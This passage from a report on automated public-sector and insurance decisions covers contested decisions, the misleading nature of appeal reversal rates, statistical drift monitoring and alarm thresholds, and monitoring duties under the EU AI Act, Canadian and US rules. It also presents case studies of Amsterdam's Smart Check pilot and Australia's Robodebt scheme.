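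Who bears the burden of proof depends on the decision. Someone who applies for a benefit normally has to show that she is entitled to it, whereas a city that stops an existing benefit normally has to prove its reasons. In both cases, the person usually goes without the benefit while she waits, because an objection does not generally suspend the decision. American welfare recipients, however, are entitled under *Goldberg v. Kelly* to a hearing before their payments stop.

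Even a successful appeal can come too late to prevent much of a platform worker's loss. Driving for companies such as Uber and Lyft is the main source of income for many drivers in California, according to *Fired by an App* (2023), a report on account deactivations. A driver who wins back his account after a month may still have missed that month's rent.

The GDPR is vague about what happens when someone contests an automated decision. The controller normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request. But Article 22 does not specify whether the reviewer must be independent of the original decision, consider new evidence or give reasons for refusing to change it. The Platform Work Directive fills some of these gaps by requiring platforms to answer a worker's request for review in writing, with adequate reasons, within two weeks.

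### Why reversal rates mislead

Deployers and their critics both cite the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but a case involving the American insurer UnitedHealth shows that this rate can reveal little. UnitedHealth has used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care too early. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

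The families' complaint alleges that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. It describes the reversal rate as a 90% error rate. Suppose patients appealed 200 of 100,000 refusals and 180 were reversed. Those 180 refusals were wrong, but nobody re-examined the 99,800 that weren't appealed, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anything from 180 to 99,980.

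People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Those with the strongest cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all refusals. But very ill patients may be the least able to appeal, even when their cases are strong. Some refusals may also be reversed because the patient sent a new document with the appeal, in which case the original refusal was reasonable given the information available.

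A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the decisions were right, that the people who hear appeals defer to the software too, or that most claimants could not find the evidence they needed. A company can also lower its rate by quietly giving in to complaints before they become formal appeals.

The pattern is similar across the whole sector. The health research organisation KFF found that private insurers in Medicare Advantage, a US programme mainly for older people, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, or about 9.6% of all refusals. The figures include refusals made with and without software, and they do not show whether the other 90% were justified.

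A deployer can find out more by re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. In the example with 100,000 refusals, suppose it checks 400 of the 99,800 and finds that 40 were wrong. It can then combine this 10% with the result of the appeals:

share of wrong refusals = (0.002 × 90%) + (0.998 × 10%) ≈ 10.2%

This is far below the 90% reversal rate, but it means about 10,000 people were wrongly refused and did not appeal. The deployer can then look for what their cases have in common. If the software counted loans as income in several of them, staff can search the logs for all other cases with the same mistake and correct those decisions without waiting for complaints.

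## Monitoring, incident reporting and stopping a system

To notice when a system gets worse, a deployer has to repeat its measurements and compare them over time, because checking one sample of decisions only shows how well the system worked in one period. Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software. For example, a welfare model trained when most applicants had a single employer may misjudge people who earn money through several apps. Statisticians call this drift. Errors can also start with an update from the provider, a new format in the population register, or staff who stop reading the files.

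### Indicators, alarms and a person who must act

The table lists indicators that a welfare office could follow.

| Indicator | When the office knows it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with missing or unusual input values | Same day | A data source has changed |
| Share of claims flagged | Same day | The applicants, the data or the model have changed |
| Override rate | Within days | The flags are worse, or staff have changed how they review them |
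| Share of flagged claims that contain errors | Weeks or months later | The model has become less precise |
| Share of faulty claims in a random sample of unflagged ones | Weeks or months later | The model misses more errors |
| Successful objections, with the reasons | Months or years later | A rule or a type of data is wrong |

The office should calculate these figures separately for groups such as women and men, because the total can stay stable while one group's figure rises and another's falls.

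When outcomes arrive late or never, Solozobov proposes monitoring changes in inputs, decision times and override rates. In his framework, such changes may indicate that an organisation's records no longer represent how it makes decisions. They do not show that the decisions are wrong. A rise in flagged claims, for example, could mean that more people have made mistakes on a new form.

The office then has to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a month and normally flags 140. If only chance is at work, the number flagged will stay between about 118 and 162 in roughly 19 months out of 20. If the office follows ten indicators with limits this narrow, it should expect about six false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them. With limits of 107 and 173, and equally wide ones for the other indicators, it would get a false alarm about once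 in three years but would be slower to notice a real problem.

The office can set two limits for each indicator, one that triggers an inquiry and a wider one that triggers a pause. For both, it should name the person who must respond, set a deadline, and give that person authority to switch the software off. The office also needs another way to handle claims while the software is off. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires federal departments to have continuity plans for systems at the higher impact levels in case those systems are unavailable.

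### Late and missing outcomes

The most useful indicators depend on knowing whether a claim was correct, and the office often learns this late. If it flags a claim on 9 May and the investigation takes eight weeks, it finds out in July whether the flag was justified. An objection in the autumn or a court ruling the following year could still change that finding. If a fault began in May, the office would wrongly investigate people for two months before the results showed it.

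Counting the investigations that close in a given month can also mislead, because simple cases usually close first. It is safer to group claims by the month the software scored them. The office can then compare April's and May's claims, each after eight weeks.

The office never learns whether some claims were faulty, because it investigates mainly those the software flags. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 monthly claims contain errors. The software flags 200 claims, including 60 of the faulty ones, and misses the other 40. Then a new kind of error that the software does not detect becomes common, and the number of missed faulty claims rises from 40 to 120. The office still finds 60 errors in 200 flagged claims, so the software's precision stays at 30%, but its miss rate has risen from 40% to 67%.

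A random sample would reveal the change. If the office checked 100 of the 800 unflagged claims, it would expect to find about 5 faulty ones in a normal month and 15 after the change. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, recommend that Dutch cities add random samples when they re-examine benefit recipients. One reason is that a model retrained only on the claims it selected can reinforce its past choices. Random checks impose on people whom nobody suspects, so the office should start with the paperwork and avoid home visits where it can.

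### How many claims it takes to detect a change

Even with perfect information about outcomes, a small office may have too few claims to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, and the office wants to know if this false positive rate has risen to 13%. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which they call 80% power. The number of correct claims needed in each period is then approximately:

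*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets:

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The table applies this to a small office that receives 90 correct claims a month, 9 of them from a minority group.

| Rise in the false positive rate | Correct claims needed in each period | Time for the whole office | Time for the minority group |
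|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 13% | 1,770 | 20 months | 16 years |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 2 months | 22 months |

The office needs the same number of claims from before the change, and more if it has to estimate from a sample which claims were correct. So a small office's report that it found no significant difference for a minority group is very weak evidence that the group is safe.

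If 50 such offices used the same model and combined their data, they would have 1,770 correct claims in about 12 days, although the combined figure could hide a problem in one city. An office with few claims can also learn from individual files, because it can correct a mistake in one without proving that the overall error rate has risen.

### What the monitoring rules require

The AI Act divides monitoring between the deployer and the provider. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform both the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor.

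Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The provider is well placed to combine results from many small deployers. But it cannot tell which flagged claims were correct unless the deployers report this, and the article does not specify which outcomes they must send.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider and then the authority. The duties in Articles 72 and 73, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, probably won't apply to hiring or welfare software until December 2027.

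The legal definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes a malfunction that leads to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template. The draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

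Incident reporting works better for sudden failures than for gradual ones. A hiring tool that rejects slightly too many women may produce no single event that anyone would call an incident. A provider may also deny infringing anyone's rights until a court or regulator decides, which took years in the Uber case.

The 2023 version of Canada's Directive requires departments to develop processes for monitoring a system's outcomes on a schedule, to guard against unintended results and to check that the system complies with the law. Departments must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. A poor monitoring result does not by itself oblige a department to stop using the system.

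The current rules for United States federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Agencies must monitor high-impact uses of AI for adverse effects and for changes in the system or its context. They must stop any such use that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice with written reasons.

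| Rule | Who monitors | Who must learn of a problem | When use must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Provider or distributor, and market surveillance authority | When the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Nobody outside under this article | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents | Market surveillance authority | Not automatically, but the authority can act |
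| Canada's Directive | Department | The public, through information on effectiveness | Not specified |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency | Agency officials, and the budget office on request | When the use does not meet the minimum practices |

None of these rules sets an error rate or a gap between groups at which use must stop. The AI Act and the American memorandum contain a duty to stop, but the deployer is usually the first to judge whether that duty applies.

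### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model on real applicants before adopting it permanently. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. More than half of its existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

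The city measured fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of everyone in that group, including those whose claims were faulty. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. Among the applicants it flagged, however, the model was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch ones. The city preferred the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

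Before the pilot, officials re-examined applications from 2021 and 2022 that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team then reweighted the training data. Among claims that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the opposite for claims that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly disappeared.

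Most of the bodies the city consulted approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to stop it. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its comments had led the team to drop age and other variables, but it had no power to end the project.

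In the 2023 live pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding claims that deserved investigation. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, which reversed its earlier bias.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the claims in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. The city could have noticed the excess of flags within weeks, without waiting for outcomes, and raised the threshold. The new bias was harder to explain than the excess of flags.

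Part of that bias may have been due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men, for example, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. The city would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to detect that difference with 80% power. The team could not rule out discrimination either, and its manager wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

The project team saw the signal, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, had the power to act on it. In late November 2023 he told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot, and he later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased algorithm. The team had agreed to judge the model on bias and on whether it outperformed caseworkers, but neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center mentions a numerical limit at which the pilot had to end.

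The two accounts also disagree about whether a person reviewed the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center says one did, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications.

After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, so the process was still not fair. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Outsiders can't learn much about the result from the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, which lists the model as out of use without giving a reason and still includes the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff.

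### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and continued until late 2019. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

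Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly declared no income while on benefits in the second half. The software would divide A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and assume she had earned A$500 in each fortnight she was on benefits. By law, her entitlement depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she could receive a demand for money she did not owe.

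The department had early evidence that the software would have to use averages for many people, because only about 40% of those in the 2015 pilots made contact. It fully introduced the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, according to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

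The table shows the main warnings and what the government did about them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social services lawyers doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | The proposal to cabinet does not mention averaging |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Newspapers report false debts, and a welfare organisation writes to the minister | The department pauses the online system for improvements, then resumes |
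| From 2016 | A tribunal repeatedly rejects debts based on averaging | The department corrects individual cases but keeps the method |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | In November the minister announces an end to debts based only on averaging |

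In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister from the government that set up the inquiry says it counted 424 tribunal decisions against averaging. Another 114 decisions accepted the method, but the Royal Commissioner found that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those cases, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department did not appeal the rulings against averaging or apply their reasoning to other cases. It could ignore them more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

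The department could act on these rulings without a statistical test, because an average that could not prove one person's debt could not prove any other debt based on an average alone. A deployer should therefore count successful appeals and read the reasons for them, since a single ruling can reveal a fault that affects every case.

Many people, including recipients, government lawyers and tribunal members, saw that something was wrong, but few could stop the scheme. The tribunal could only set aside one debt at a time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, could only report and recommend. Ministers and department heads had the power to stop averaging, but the government had budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures, most of it from the scheme.

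The Ombudsman's investigation made it easier to keep the system running, because his April 2017 report concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years afterwards. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal to cabinet, and that four other people referred to the Commission had not acted corruptly.

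Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and their cases finally forced the government to change its position. It later promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. The government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*. None of them sets a point at which an agency must suspend a system. Publishing the rulings might have helped in 2017, when few outsiders could read them. It would probably have made less difference inside the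 government by August 2018, when officials already had written advice that averaging was not permissible.
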